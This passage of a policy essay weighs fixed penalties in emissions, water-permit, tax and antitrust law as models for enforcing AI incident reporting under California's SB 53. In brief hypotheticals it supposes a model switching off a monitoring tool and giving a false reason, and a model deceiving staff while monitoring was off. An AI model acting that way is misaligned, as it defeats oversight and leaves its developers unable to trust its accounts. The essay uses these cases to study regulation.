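- Operators have four months to prepare, and receive new allowances two months before the deadline.
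- The €40 rate was about double the expected market price of an allowance, which the Court did not think excessive.
- Governments may send warnings and reminders, so that honest operators don't miss the date.

The Court added that strict and consistent treatment was especially necessary while the EU was launching an entirely new scheme. Supporters of a fixed AI penalty could make the same argument about frontier AI laws.

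German authorities also applied the full €100 rate in a sympathetic case. A company had gone out of business, and its insolvency administrator, Bitter, argued that it no longer had to surrender allowances for 2011. The authorities imposed the penalty anyway, and the Court upheld it in 2015, according to the legal database InforMEA. Cases reach the Court of Justice only after officials have imposed the penalty, so they can't show how often officials fail to do so. But authorities in two countries imposed it despite strong reasons for leniency.

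In another German case that year, an operator had surrendered allowances matching its emissions report, which an independent verifier had approved. Officials later found that the report understated the emissions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2015) held that the €100 penalty did not apply. Member states instead had to choose a sanction themselves, under a general clause that requires penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The fixed penalty therefore covers a failure to surrender enough allowances to match reported emissions, but penalizing an inaccurate report requires judgment.

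The Court settled even the simple question of what the penalty punished only more than six years after the missed deadline. Čičak, in *The Principle of Proportionality and the Billerud Ruling*, traces the case to problems in interpreting the penalty. The companies argued that "excess emissions" meant polluting too much, but the Court decided that it meant failing to surrender enough allowances on time.

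### New Jersey's minimum fines for water pollution

Factories and sewage works that discharge into American rivers need a permit, which limits each pollutant and requires them to test their own wastewater and report the results. In the late 1980s, many dischargers in New Jersey ignored their permits, and the state did little to enforce them. The Clean Water Enforcement Act of 1990 made fines mandatory for some violations. Under the text published by FindLaw, the state's environmental department "shall assess, with no discretion" at least $1,000 for each serious violation, and at least $5,000 for a violation that makes a company a "significant noncomplier". A violation is serious if a discharge exceeds the limit by 20% for a hazardous pollutant or 40% for any other. The department has six months to impose the $1,000 fine.

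The law also requires annual inspections and lists the acceptable excuses. A company avoids the fine if it proves that an exceptional event such as a flood caused the violation, that it had to divert waste to prevent injury or severe damage, or that the laboratory made an error. The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *2004 Annual Report of the Clean Water Enforcement Act* (2006) records that the department accepted 28 of these defences in 2004 and rejected 16. Officials therefore had no discretion over the amount of the fine, but they still had to judge whether the company deserved one.

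| New Jersey | 1992 | 2000 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious violations | 847 | 107 | 234 |
| All violations that drew a fine | 2,483 | — | 648 |

These falls are impressive, although serious violations more than doubled between 2000 and 2004. However, the series has no figures from before the minimum fines took effect and no comparison state. The department also counts violations when it takes formal action over them, so it would report fewer if it took formal action less often.

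Inspections of plants discharging into surface water fell from 2,550 in 1992 to 1,015 in 2000, according to *Mandatory Minimum Penalties* (2004), a report by TexPIRG Education Fund, a Texas campaign group that wanted other states to copy the law. A governor who took office in 1994 declared the state "open for business", abolished the office of the environmental prosecutor and cut the department's budget by 10%. The minimum fines stayed in place, but the law could not stop a governor from cutting the money for finding violations. TexPIRG also objected that the law let the department settle a disputed fine for half the original sum, when the previous minimum had been 75%.

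### California's backlog

California's legislators acted for a similar reason. The Legislative Analyst's Office, the state's nonpartisan budget adviser, found in its *1999-00 Analysis* that the regional water boards recorded 4,748 violations in 1996–97, took formal action on 5% of them and issued penalties equal in number to 1%. The boards sent warning letters for almost all the rest. Boards in different regions also treated similar companies differently. The office recommended mandatory minimum penalties and cited New Jersey's success.

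From 1 January 2000, section 13385 of the state's Water Code required the boards to fine a discharger at least $3,000 for each serious violation, defined much as in New Jersey, and for repeated smaller ones. From 2004, each full 30 days that a monitoring report was late counted as a serious violation.

The boards issued more fines after the minimum took effect. They had imposed 18 penalties on wastewater dischargers in 1996–97. In each of the first five years under the minimum, they brought between 88 and 121 penalty cases, according to the State Water Resources Control Board's *Water Code Section 13385 Enforcement Report* for 2008. The legislature had also given the boards an extra $3.5 million for inspections in 1999–2000, so the minimum can't account for the whole increase. Still, enforcement rose fivefold when opponents of fixed penalties would have predicted the opposite, though the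 fine was small enough that nobody had much reason to avoid it.

But many violations went years without a fine. At the end of 2007, according to the state's database, 43% of the 18,442 violations subject to a minimum penalty had not drawn one. Staff who checked the records for the State Water Resources Control Board's *Report of the Statewide Initiative On Mandatory Minimum Penalty Enforcement* (2009) found thousands more that the database had missed. In all, 12,348 violations at 464 facilities had led to no enforcement.

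The board blamed this on a lack of staff to check reports, confirm violations and prosecute them, and noted that the legislature had never funded the extra work the minimum created. The pattern over time fits that explanation, with reluctance playing little part. The boards were slow but eventually dealt with most violations. By the end of 2008, they had dealt with 97% of the violations from 2000, but only 59% of those from 2006.

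Staff had exempted 5,544 violations since 2000, and the review found 311 exemptions with no apparent basis in law. In some of these, officials had dropped the fine for a late report once the report arrived, as a reasonable official with discretion might do. The review attributed such errors mainly to misreading the statute or the software. Even if all 311 were deliberate attempts to avoid imposing the penalty, they were a small share of the total.

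In 2008 the state launched a campaign to clear the backlog. Staff sent most companies a letter offering to close the matter if they paid the minimum in full.

| Violations subject to a minimum fine | Number | What the boards had done |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2007, as recorded at the end of 2007 | 18,442 | Fined 57% |
| 2000–2008, after the campaign began | 23,097 | Fined or opened a formal case over 74%; offered to settle another 14% |
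| 2024, as recorded in December 2025 | 1,428 | Taken some action over 47%; fully resolved 22% |

The campaign worked, but it occupied the Los Angeles board's whole enforcement unit for many months, and inspections and responses to complaints suffered. The unit had planned to seek more than the minimum in at least four cases, but decided to issue them at the minimum because it had run out of time. Across the state, officials thought that fewer than 1% of the facilities deserved a higher fine, although they had expected up to 10%. The minimum had become the usual penalty, and as late as 2012–13, 95 of the 103 wastewater penalties dealt with mandatory minimums, according to the State Water Resources Control Board's *The California Water Boards' Annual Performance Report*. Another 1,667 violations more than 18 months old were still pending.

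A mandatory fine can therefore weaken enforcement even when no one dodges it, because officials who must pursue every $3,000 violation have less time for the company that deserves a $3 million case. The board's publications differ on how much time a minimum fine saves. The performance report describes minimum-fine cases as less work, because staff need not weigh all the factors that a discretionary fine requires. The State Water Resources Control Board's *Mandatory Minimum Penalties (MMPs) Update* warns that companies often contest these cases, which can take as much staff time as any other.

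The late-report rule caused the most resentment, and it is the part most like an AI reporting duty. By the board's calculation, a company that missed its quarterly reports for a year owed at least $30,000, even if it had discharged nothing. A company that had never taken the samples could not go back and collect them, so it could not stop its fines from growing. Staff proposed accepting a sworn statement explaining the gap in place of the missing report. They also proposed deciding that a report of no discharge was not a "discharge monitoring report", which would exempt it from the mandatory fine. Officials who couldn't lower the penalty were narrowing the rule that triggers it, although they did so openly and for a good reason. Legislators later softened the rule. Under the version in LegalFix's *Section 13385.1*, some first-time offenders owe a single $3,000 fine for each late report instead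 of one for every 30 days.

The evidence that mandatory penalties improve compliance is encouraging but inconclusive. Of about 500 facilities that had faced enforcement over a mandatory penalty by the end of 2008, 77% had reported no further violation of that kind, although some had been fined only recently. The State Water Resources Control Board's *2024 Water Code Section 13385(o) Enforcement Report* counts about 37% fewer such violations in 2024 than in 2010. It also credits the minimum penalties for the fact that wastewater dischargers face more enforcement than companies in the board's other programmes. Regulators seldom fined stormwater violations, which had no minimum penalty. CCKA's *Clean Water Accountability Report* (2020), by a coalition of California clean-water campaigners, counted 16 penalties for 3,316 stormwater violations in 2018 and 2019, although regulators sent notices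 about most of them.

### The tax penalty that the IRS could not cancel

Section 6707A of the US tax code comes closest to a large, rigid penalty for failing to disclose information to the government. Congress added it in 2004 to make taxpayers disclose "listed transactions", schemes that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had publicly identified as tax avoidance. A company that did not disclose one on its return owed $200,000, and an individual owed $100,000. A small-business owner who left it off both the company's return and their own could owe $300,000 for each year. The amount did not depend on how much tax the scheme had saved, ignorance was no excuse, and the IRS commissioner had no power to rescind the penalty for a listed transaction.

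Congress had wealthy taxpayers and large companies in mind, but the complaints came from small businesses. Promoters had sold some of them schemes as legal ways to provide employee pensions and other benefits, and the IRS only later classified the schemes as listed transactions. Accounting Today's *IRS Extends Moratorium on Small Business Penalties* reports fines of $300,000 a year on transactions that had saved as little as $15,000 in tax. Accounting Today's *IRS Extends Moratorium on Small Business Tax Shelter Penalties* notes that Nina Olson, the National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers' interests inside the IRS, also called the penalties disproportionate.

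The IRS had applied the law. Nothing in the record suggests that its staff went easy on small firms, and a Senate Finance Committee (2009) press release included a demand that the agency study why *only* small businesses had paid. The release suggested that small businesses were less likely than big corporations to have expensive lawyers.

On 12 June 2009, leaders of the tax committees in both houses of Congress asked the IRS commissioner, Douglas Shulman, to stop collecting the penalty. They pointed out that the IRS had general authority over collection, even though it could not cancel the penalty (Senate Finance Committee, *Lawmakers Concerned About Unfair Penalties on Small Businesses*, 2009). Shulman agreed on 6 July. Until 30 September, the agency would not try to collect from individuals whose schemes had saved them less than $100,000 in tax, or from others whose schemes had saved less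 than $200,000 (IRS follow-up letter, 2009).

The IRS extended the pause to the end of the year, and then to June 2010, but the debts still existed. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican on the Finance Committee, protested that the IRS was still placing liens on small businesses' property, and he threatened to block Treasury nominations, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

Congress changed the law in September 2010. The penalty became 75% of the tax saved, with the old fixed sums as maximums and a minimum of $5,000 for individuals and $10,000 for others. The change applied retroactively to penalties imposed after 2006. A company that had saved $15,000 through a listed transaction now owed $11,250 instead of $200,000.

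It was legislators who broke this commitment, not the officials whom supporters of fixed penalties usually distrust. The statute barred the commissioner from waiving the penalty, and the legislators who had imposed that restriction later asked for it to be lifted. Kydland and Prescott wanted legislatures to make rules slow to change so that such reversals would be harder. Section 6707A lasted six years in its original form, and in the last of those years the IRS did not collect the penalty in smaller cases.

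The new penalty does less to deter deliberate cheating. Suppose a company hides a scheme that saves $100,000 in tax, and must repay that sum plus the penalty if caught. Ignoring interest and other penalties, hiding the scheme was profitable under the old $200,000 penalty only if the chance of being caught was below 33%. Under the new $75,000 penalty, it is profitable if the chance is below 57%. A penalty lowered to spare confused taxpayers also applies to dishonest ones, unless the law distinguishes between them.

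### The pollutants that the EPA did not list

Officials did impose the section 6707A penalty, but politicians then stepped in to help the companies. Mendeloff used the old rules on hazardous air pollutants as an example of a law too strict to enforce. The 1970 Clean Air Act gave the EPA 180 days to propose a standard once it listed a substance as hazardous, so officials avoided listing substances.

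The agency could not soften the standard, but it decided which pollutants went on the list that triggered it, and in twenty years it issued standards for only seven substances. In 1990, in the same amendments that created the Acid Rain Program, Congress wrote a list of 189 pollutants into the statute and told the agency to begin with standards based on what the cleanest existing plants achieved. This removed the agency's choice about which pollutants to list and made the standards easier to meet. Either change alone might not have been enough, since a fixed list tied to an impossible standard would still have given the agency a reason to delay.

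This case involved a strict standard but no fixed fine, so it isn't evidence about the size of penalties. It does show that officials who dislike an automatic consequence revisit the decision that triggers it. When a smokestack monitor triggers the consequence, officials have no such decision to revisit.

### What an excess ton has that an AI incident lacks

The automatic penalties that worked had four things in common: regulators measured the conduct continuously or nearly so, anyone could tell whether a breach had occurred, the fine per unit was modest, and officials handled many similar cases. Critical safety incidents under the state AI laws fit most of these conditions poorly.

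| | Excess ton of emissions | Water-permit violation | Undisclosed tax shelter | Critical safety incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How officials find out | Instruments in the smokestack | The company's own test results | Tax audit | The company's report, or a leak |
| What settles whether there was a breach | Subtraction | Comparing a reading with a limit | Whether a scheme resembles one on the IRS's list | Judgment about cause, harm and risk |
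| Fixed amount | $5,053 or €100 a ton | $1,000 to $5,000 | Up to $300,000 a year before 2010 | None now; at least $1 million a day under a floor like the Senate bill's |

No instrument detects when a model has deceived its developer. The evidence is in the company's logs, if it kept them, and somebody has to read them and recognise what happened. Water pollution is the better comparison here, because dischargers also report on themselves. But a discharger must report every month or quarter whether or not anything has gone wrong, so the regulator can see when a report is missing. A developer reports only when it believes there has been an incident, so a regulator that receives no report can't tell whether nothing happened or the company hid it. Nor can a regulator remind a developer that a deadline is coming, as Europe's governments can remind operators about 30 April, because the developer's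 deadline starts with an event only its own staff know about.

It can be unclear whether a company had to report an incident. Suppose a model working on a company's code switches off a monitoring tool and later gives a false reason. One engineer thinks it was evading oversight, while another thinks it was clearing an obstacle to its task and then made up an explanation. Whether the company had to report this depends on whether the model was deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, whether a test had provoked it, and whether the episode showed a "materially" higher risk of catastrophe. Honest lawyers could disagree on all three. Even when the Billerud companies and the Swedish authorities agreed on all the facts and figures, it took until 2013 to settle what one phrase meant.

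A fixed penalty would make the disagreement worse, because the penalty would depend entirely on the definition. The EU's judges avoided this problem by ruling that the €100 charge did not apply to reports that turned out to be wrong. Section 6707A had no such limit, and it penalized people who did not know their pension plan was a listed transaction.

Compliance with some parts of the AI laws is easy to judge. Anyone can check whether a developer has published a safety framework or filed a disclosure statement. Once a company admits that an incident occurred and when it knew, anyone can count the hours to see whether its report was late. But these breaches are also the least likely to hide a disaster, since a company that files late has still filed.

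California's fine for a missing water report works out at $100 a day, and the Senate bill's minimum is 10,000 times that, or $1 million a day. Frontier developers have much more revenue than most sewage works, so setting fines in proportion to revenue would justify a good part of the difference. But the Senate bill's minimum isn't tied to the cost of complying, as the EU's early emissions penalty was. The EU charged roughly twice that cost for each ton a company was short. Reporting an incident takes a few days of staff time, while hiding a serious one could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the company, so no single fine could be about twice both amounts.

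Section 6707A suggests what happens when the penalty has no such anchor and small companies have to pay it. If a developer with $100 million in revenue were fined $365 million for withholding a file it honestly thought it didn't have to hand over, it would have as strong a complaint to take to Congress as the owner with the $15,000 tax saving.

The water boards and the emissions regulators benefited from handling many penalty cases. Courts had enough disputes to settle what the terms meant, staff could write standard letters, and companies saw their neighbours pay. One harsh result among many ordinary ones did not discredit the system. The handful of frontier developers will produce few penalty cases, and no two are likely to be alike. If the first one looks unjust, it could discredit the system, because there may be no other examples.

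The small number of cases would spare a state attorney general California's main problem, since there would not be 12,000 late incident reports to handle. But even with a fixed penalty, the attorney general would still have to decide to sue and then prove the violation under the state AI laws. Power plants, by contrast, pay without waiting for a demand, and California's companies paid once staff had checked the data and sent a letter.

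## Would companies still report incidents?

Instruments in a smokestack record every excess ton of pollution, but a regulator will learn of most AI incidents only if the developer reports them. A penalty that discourages reporting could therefore do the public more harm through lost information than good through deterrence. Large fines for hiding an incident encourage companies to report it, but large fines for something the report would reveal discourage them.

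### When it pays to report

Suppose a developer finds that something has gone badly wrong, and nobody outside the company knows. Let F be the fine for whatever the report would reveal, S an extra penalty for concealment, and q the chance that the authorities find out anyway. If the company reports, it pays F. If it hides the incident, it pays F + S with probability q, and otherwise nothing. A company that is neutral about risk and cares only about the fines will report if F ≤ q(F + S), which is the same as:

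S ≥ F(1 − q)/q

If the fine for an incident is $1 billion and a company that hides it has a 10% chance of being caught, the added penalty for concealment has to be at least $9 billion. Hiding the incident then carries a 10% chance of losing $10 billion, which on average is no better than paying the $1 billion fine. If the fine doubles, the concealment penalty must double too. At the Senate bill's minimum of $1 million a day, a $9 billion penalty would take almost 25 years to build up.

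| Chance of discovery if the company hides the incident | Concealment penalty needed when F is $1 billion |
|---|---|
| 5% | $19 billion |
| 10% | $9 billion |
| 25% | $3 billion |
| 50% | $1 billion |
| 80% | $250 million |

If a leniency rule cancels the fixed penalty F for companies that report, they pay nothing, while a company that hides an incident still risks F plus the concealment penalty S. Any positive S is then enough to make reporting cheaper.

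Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, reached the same condition and used it to work out how much leniency a government should offer. They concluded that a company that reports an incident should pay the penalty it could otherwise expect, or slightly less. If the fine is $1 billion and the chance of discovery is 10%, a company that reports should pay just under $100 million. The company still has as much reason to avoid the incident, because it expects to lose about $100 million either way. The government saves the cost of investigating companies that report, and can deal with the harm sooner.

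The discount therefore has to be large when the chance of being caught is small. Kaplow and Shavell thought real discounts were often too small to persuade people to report. Cancelling the fine altogether goes further than their model requires, and means the fine gives a company no reason to prevent an incident that it intends to report.

A non-waivable fine for an incident rules out a lower fine for companies that report it. If nothing else punishes concealment, a company pays the same whether it reports the incident or is caught hiding it, so a company concerned only with fines will stay silent unless it is sure of being caught.

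The same model supports a harsh penalty for silence. If the penalty is high enough, everyone with something to report does so, and the government never has to impose it on them. Kaplow and Shavell point out that even a threat of prison then costs the government little. But if investigators make mistakes, the only people left to punish for silence are innocent people wrongly found guilty, because every guilty party has confessed. An AI developer would be in this position if its lawyers correctly decided that an event was not a critical safety incident and a court later disagreed. A harsher and more automatic penalty makes such a mistake more harmful, which is a good reason to apply it only to companies that knew they had something to report.

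Even with the right discount, some companies will fail to report an incident because they don't realise the law covers it, and no penalty can make them report it in that case. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a firm that doesn't know a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. Similarly, an engineer who sees a model give a false reason for switching off a log may not realise that the law covers this.

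### What California actually fines

A statute can punish a developer for the incident itself, for keeping quiet about it, or for breaking its own safety framework. The framework matters here because an incident report may well lead investigators to a breach of it. AGORA's text of SB 53 gives California's position:

| Conduct | Penalty under SB 53 | What reporting does to it |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | None | Nothing to cancel |
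| Failing to report it | Up to $1 million | A timely report avoids it |
| Breaching the company's own framework | Up to $1 million | No reduction, and the report may expose it |
| A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the framework | Up to $1 million, unless the company spoke in good faith and reasonably | A misleading report could add it |

A developer that followed its framework faces no fine for a breach, so it can only lose by staying silent. For a developer that broke its framework, the fines for the breach and for failing to report could each be as high as $1 million. If both were that high, then on fines alone it should report only if it thinks the chance of discovery is at least 50%. The law strengthens the incentive to report in one way, by requiring a framework to describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If the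 framework promises prompt reporting, hiding an incident could count as a second breach, which would lower the threshold to one third.

California also limits what a company must disclose in a report. The company has to give the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It doesn't have to say whether it broke its framework. Reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, not to the attorney general, who brings penalty cases, and they are exempt from public records requests. But the office may share them with other state agencies, the legislature, the governor and the federal government, and the law doesn't bar prosecutors from using them as evidence. SB 53 doesn't reduce penalties for companies that report, although a judge who sets the fine by severity might take reporting into account.

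Current penalties are so small that a large developer will hardly consider them, but a floor like the Senate bill's would matter. Suppose a company's framework requires it to monitor its own AI agents, and the monitoring was off for 90 days, during which a model deceived the staff. Under a law that fined every breach $1 million a day, with no reductions, the company would owe $90 million if it reported the lapse. If it said nothing and investigators found out two years later, it would owe another $730 million for failing to report. Reporting would carry the lower expected penalty if the company thought the chance of discovery was above 11%, so a daily penalty for silence does push companies to report at once.

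Fixed, non-waivable penalties can discourage a company from reporting an incident it has already hidden. After a year of silence, the company would owe $455 million if it came forward. If it instead hid the incident for another two years, it would owe $1.185 billion if caught, so reporting makes financial sense only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 38%. The penalty for reporting grows each day, and because the law forbids any reduction, officials have nothing to offer a company that decides to come forward.

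### Why a bigger fine can bring companies forward

Heavy penalties can give companies more reason to report incidents, but only if reporting earns a big enough discount. Supporters of such penalties point out that leniency is worth more when the fine it cancels is large, and few companies would confess to escape a $10,000 fine.

Reporting an incident usually has costs that no regulator can waive, such as lost customers, lawsuits or a delayed product. Suppose these costs total $50 million whether the company or someone else reveals the incident, and a concealed incident again has a 10% chance of being discovered. The table shows the concealment penalty needed to make the company report.

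| Fine for what the report reveals | No leniency | Reporting cancels half the fine | Reporting cancels the whole fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $459 million | $454 million | $449 million |
| $100 million | $1.35 billion | $850 million | $350 million |
| $1 billion | $9.45 billion | $4.45 billion | None |

If a company that reports gets no discount on its fine, or only half off, a bigger fine makes reporting less attractive. If reporting cancels the fine entirely, a bigger fine makes reporting more attractive, and a $1 billion fine is enough by itself to make the company report. Bigger fines encourage reporting only when the discount is more than 1 − q, where q is the chance of discovery. That threshold is 90% in this example, and it would be 50% if the chance of discovery were 50%.

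The best evidence that severe penalties and leniency can work together comes from price-fixing enforcement. Since 1978, the US Justice Department has offered leniency to companies that confess to taking part in a cartel, but few applied while officials had wide discretion over who received it. In 1993 the department made amnesty automatic for the first company to come forward before an investigation began, and extended it to executives who cooperated. Applications rose from roughly one a year to more than one a month.

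The economist Nathan Miller studied the effect in 2009, using two decades of federal cartel cases beginning in 1985. Nobody can count undetected cartels, so Miller looked at when cartels were discovered. If the new policy exposed existing cartels, discoveries should jump right after 1993. If it also deterred new ones, discoveries should later fall below their old level. Miller found both changes, and his model estimated that the policy raised the government's cartel detection rate by 62% and cut the rate at which companies formed cartels by 59%.

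These are large effects, but the evidence comes from one change in one country, with no comparison group, and penalties for price-fixing were also rising in the 1990s. Congress evidently thought amnesty and heavier penalties belonged together. In 2004 it raised the maximum corporate fine from $10 million to $100 million and the maximum prison term from three years to ten. The same law let companies with amnesty pay their victims single damages instead of triple if they cooperated with those victims.

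Amnesty works well against cartels partly because each member knows that the others could confess first. An AI developer that hides an incident has no rival with evidence who might do so, and the same offer would probably bring in fewer reports. The 1993 reform is still relevant to how rigid penalties should be, because it let companies count on the reward for confessing. A prosecutor who already has a confession is tempted to punish it, much as the government in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example is tempted to build the dam once people have built houses there, so companies have reason to distrust a promise of leniency that an official can withdraw.

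### Companies that stop looking

A company might also prefer not to know about incidents in the first place. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, pointed out that when a company polices its own staff, it prevents some offences but also produces evidence of the rest. If that evidence raises expected fines more than prevention lowers them, a company that is liable for every offence may have an incentive to monitor less.

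Suppose a developer without a monitoring team has ten violations a year, each with a 10% chance of leading to a fine, so it expects to pay one fine a year. A monitoring team would prevent four of them. But it would also write reports, keep logs and employ people who might talk, and so raise the chance of a fine for each of the other six to 30%. The company would then expect 1.8 fines a year. Whether the team is worth having depends on the size of the fine:

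| | Fine of $1 million | Fine of $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the team | $4 million | $4 million |
| Extra fines expected | $0.8 million | $80 million |
| Saved by preventing four violations, at $5 million each in repairs and disruption | $20 million | $20 million |
| Result for the company | Gains $15.2 million | Loses $64 million |

The larger fine makes a sensible safety team a liability, because the problems it finds could expose the company to the penalty. That would be especially harmful in AI, where evidence that a model deceived its developer may exist only in logs the company chose to keep. California's reporting duty has the same weakness, because its 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, and a developer that doesn't look will discover fewer incidents.

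If the company could report what its team found and have those fines cancelled, most of the extra exposure would disappear. A legislature could also fine companies for failing to monitor, regardless of what monitoring finds. SB 53 does this indirectly, because a large developer that promises in its framework to watch for incidents and doesn't has broken the law even if nothing went wrong. But the company writes the framework, so a heavy fixed fine for breaching it would give the company a reason to promise very little.

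### Polluters that turned themselves in

Under its Audit Policy, which began in 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives the penalty for a company that finds and reports its own violation, although it can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules. The agency also gives a loose assurance that it won't refer the case for criminal prosecution. According to *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008), nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations this way between 1997 and 2003. Some violations were serious, such as shipping hazardous waste to unauthorised sites, and others were paperwork failures, such as not reporting toxic emissions or mislabelling materials.

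To qualify for leniency, the company must report the violation in writing within 21 days of discovering it, usually fix the problem within 60 days, and take steps to prevent a recurrence. Repeat violations don't qualify, and neither do those found through legally required monitoring. The policy also excludes violations that caused serious actual harm or may have presented an imminent and substantial danger.

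Those exclusions would leave a similar policy for AI with little to cover. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The fourth, deception by a model, counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a developer's framework requires it to monitor its models, incidents caught by that monitoring might also not count as voluntarily discovered. An AI version would have to forgive something other than the harm, most naturally the framework breach that a report exposes.

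Researchers disagree about what makes companies use the policy. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) used comprehensive data on the policy and found that facilities were more likely to come forward if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. That fits the reporting model, since inspections raise q and immunity lowers F.

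*Corporate self policing and the environment* found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. It compared 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 non-users that regulators caught breaking an environmental law in the same period. This choice of comparison group probably explains much of the disagreement. Regulators often catch companies by inspecting them, so the companies that didn't disclose had probably been inspected often too. The study also found that large companies used the policy more than small ones, and that they mostly disclosed reporting violations rather than more serious emissions or permit violations. Leniency seems to have prompted many late reports but less of the information the agency most needed.

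Toffel and Short also tested whether companies that confessed went on to behave better. They followed facilities covered by the Clean Air Act and counted sudden toxic releases from accidents such as ruptured tanks and spills. Facilities that had committed to policing themselves later had fewer such releases, and regulators inspected them less, but both effects appeared only at facilities that already had clean records. In the later published version, Toffel and Short (2011) concluded that regulators were right to relax their scrutiny of companies that came forward.

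That is encouraging for anyone who wants to reward disclosure, but these facilities chose to disclose and may have been improving anyway. Disclosure could also raise suspicion. A former EPA attorney told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to treat a disclosure as a "red flag", and an inspector reasoned that a facility with one mistake was probably making others. If AI companies expect that reaction, discounting the fine won't remove their worry about reporting.

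### Pilots who report their own mistakes

American aviation goes further by having different people receive reports and impose penalties. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report unsafe events to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. It has received more than two million reports.

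The protection has firm limits. If the FAA discovers a violation by its own means, a pilot who filed a report within ten days avoids the fine or licence suspension, but the FAA still records the violation. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must have had no others on record in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes information about them to the authorities. Because these conditions are set in advance, a pilot can work out whether filing is worthwhile without relying on an official's leniency.

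The volume of reports suggests that pilots believe the promise, but nobody has properly measured the system's effect on safety. Toffel and Short cite a 2004 report by Congress's auditors, who found that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme for evaluating the system.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) recommend something similar for AI in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI agents. They want a law requiring disclosure of severe incidents, and a voluntary, anonymised database of other incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, modelled on NASA's. This division makes sense because aviation's immunity doesn't cover severe events, and because companies can learn the most from each other's near-misses but have the least reason to report them.

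Anonymity would be harder to provide in AI than in aviation, because a report about a frontier model has only a few possible authors, while a pilot's report could have come from any of hundreds of thousands of people. California will face a small version of this problem from January 2027, when its Office of Emergency Services must publish its first annual summary of incidents with the companies' identities removed.

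### Uber's payment to its hackers

In November 2016, hackers told Uber that they had copied the personal data of its customers and drivers. The data covered about 57 million people and included some 600,000 driver's licence numbers. Ten days earlier, Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, had testified to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was investigating a similar breach from 2014. Reporting the new breach would have shown the FTC that Uber's security was still failing.

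Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers who find security flaws. The hackers signed non-disclosure agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. The breach stayed secret for a year, until a new chief executive learned of it and disclosed it in November 2017. Uber then paid $148 million to settle with all fifty states and the District of Columbia.

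In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing the hackers' felony. Prosecutors wanted 15 months in prison, but the judge imposed three years' probation. On appeal, Sullivan's lawyers argued that the agreement with the hackers had authorised their access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. A federal appeals court rejected this argument and upheld the convictions in March 2025.

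Uber relabelled a theft as authorised security research, much as an AI company might relabel a real incident as an exempt test. The appeals court's decision would not bind a judge interpreting SB 53, but it gives some reason to think that relabelling an incident afterwards wouldn't make it exempt.

It also shows a gap in the reporting model, which treats the company as one decision-maker. The people who decide whether to report may be protecting their own jobs and reputations, while shareholders pay the fine. A bigger corporate penalty for silence affects them less than the prospect of a criminal record. The new chief executive had no part in the original decision and could blame it on the previous leadership.

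When prosecutors agreed in 2022 not to prosecute Uber itself, they gave weight to the new management's disclosure. Under a non-waivable minimum of $1 million for each day of silence, coming forward would have exposed the company to more than $365 million in penalties, over twice what it paid. The new management might still have gone public, but its lawyers would have had a much stronger argument for staying silent. One case can't show how often this happens, because companies that successfully conceal incidents don't appear in the record.

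### Raising the chance of discovery

In the reporting model, q is the chance that a concealed incident is discovered, and raising it from 10% to 50% cuts the necessary concealment penalty by eight-ninths. Employees are the most obvious way to raise it, because hiding a serious incident at an AI company would require many engineers to stay silent. If twenty people know, and each independently has a 1% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. If each has a 3% chance, it is about 46%. With a $1 billion fine, that increase lowers the necessary concealment penalty from about $4.5 billion to $1.2 billion.

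California's law helps here, though less than its supporters hoped. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics had sought. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* reads the law more generously for hidden incidents. Only staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when they warn of a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. But failing to report an incident does break the law, and California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports that failure with reasonable cause to believe it happened. A company therefore has some reason to tell its staff when it has filed a report, so that none of them reports an omission by mistake.

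The whistleblower protections don't cover contractors or the outside firms that evaluate models, although both do a good deal of safety testing. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating, a hundredth of the maximum fine for hiding the incident. An employee can also sue for damages, and if they show that their disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

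SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them between 10% and 30% of what it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million. At those rates, a tip leading to California's maximum fine of $1 million would earn at most $300,000, which may not compensate a senior AI engineer for a lost career. A tip leading to a $365 million fine would earn at least $36.5 million. The best argument for large fines on concealment is probably that they would fund rewards large enough to make discovery more likely.

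Outside auditors could raise the chance further. They would also reduce Arlen's problem, since they could find things a company chose not to look for. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the governor's request, recommended legal safe harbours for third-party evaluators, along with whistleblower protection and incident reporting. The legislature adopted only some of this. According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, the bill's sponsors dropped a requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, to meet opponents' concerns. The enacted law requires large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors and to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

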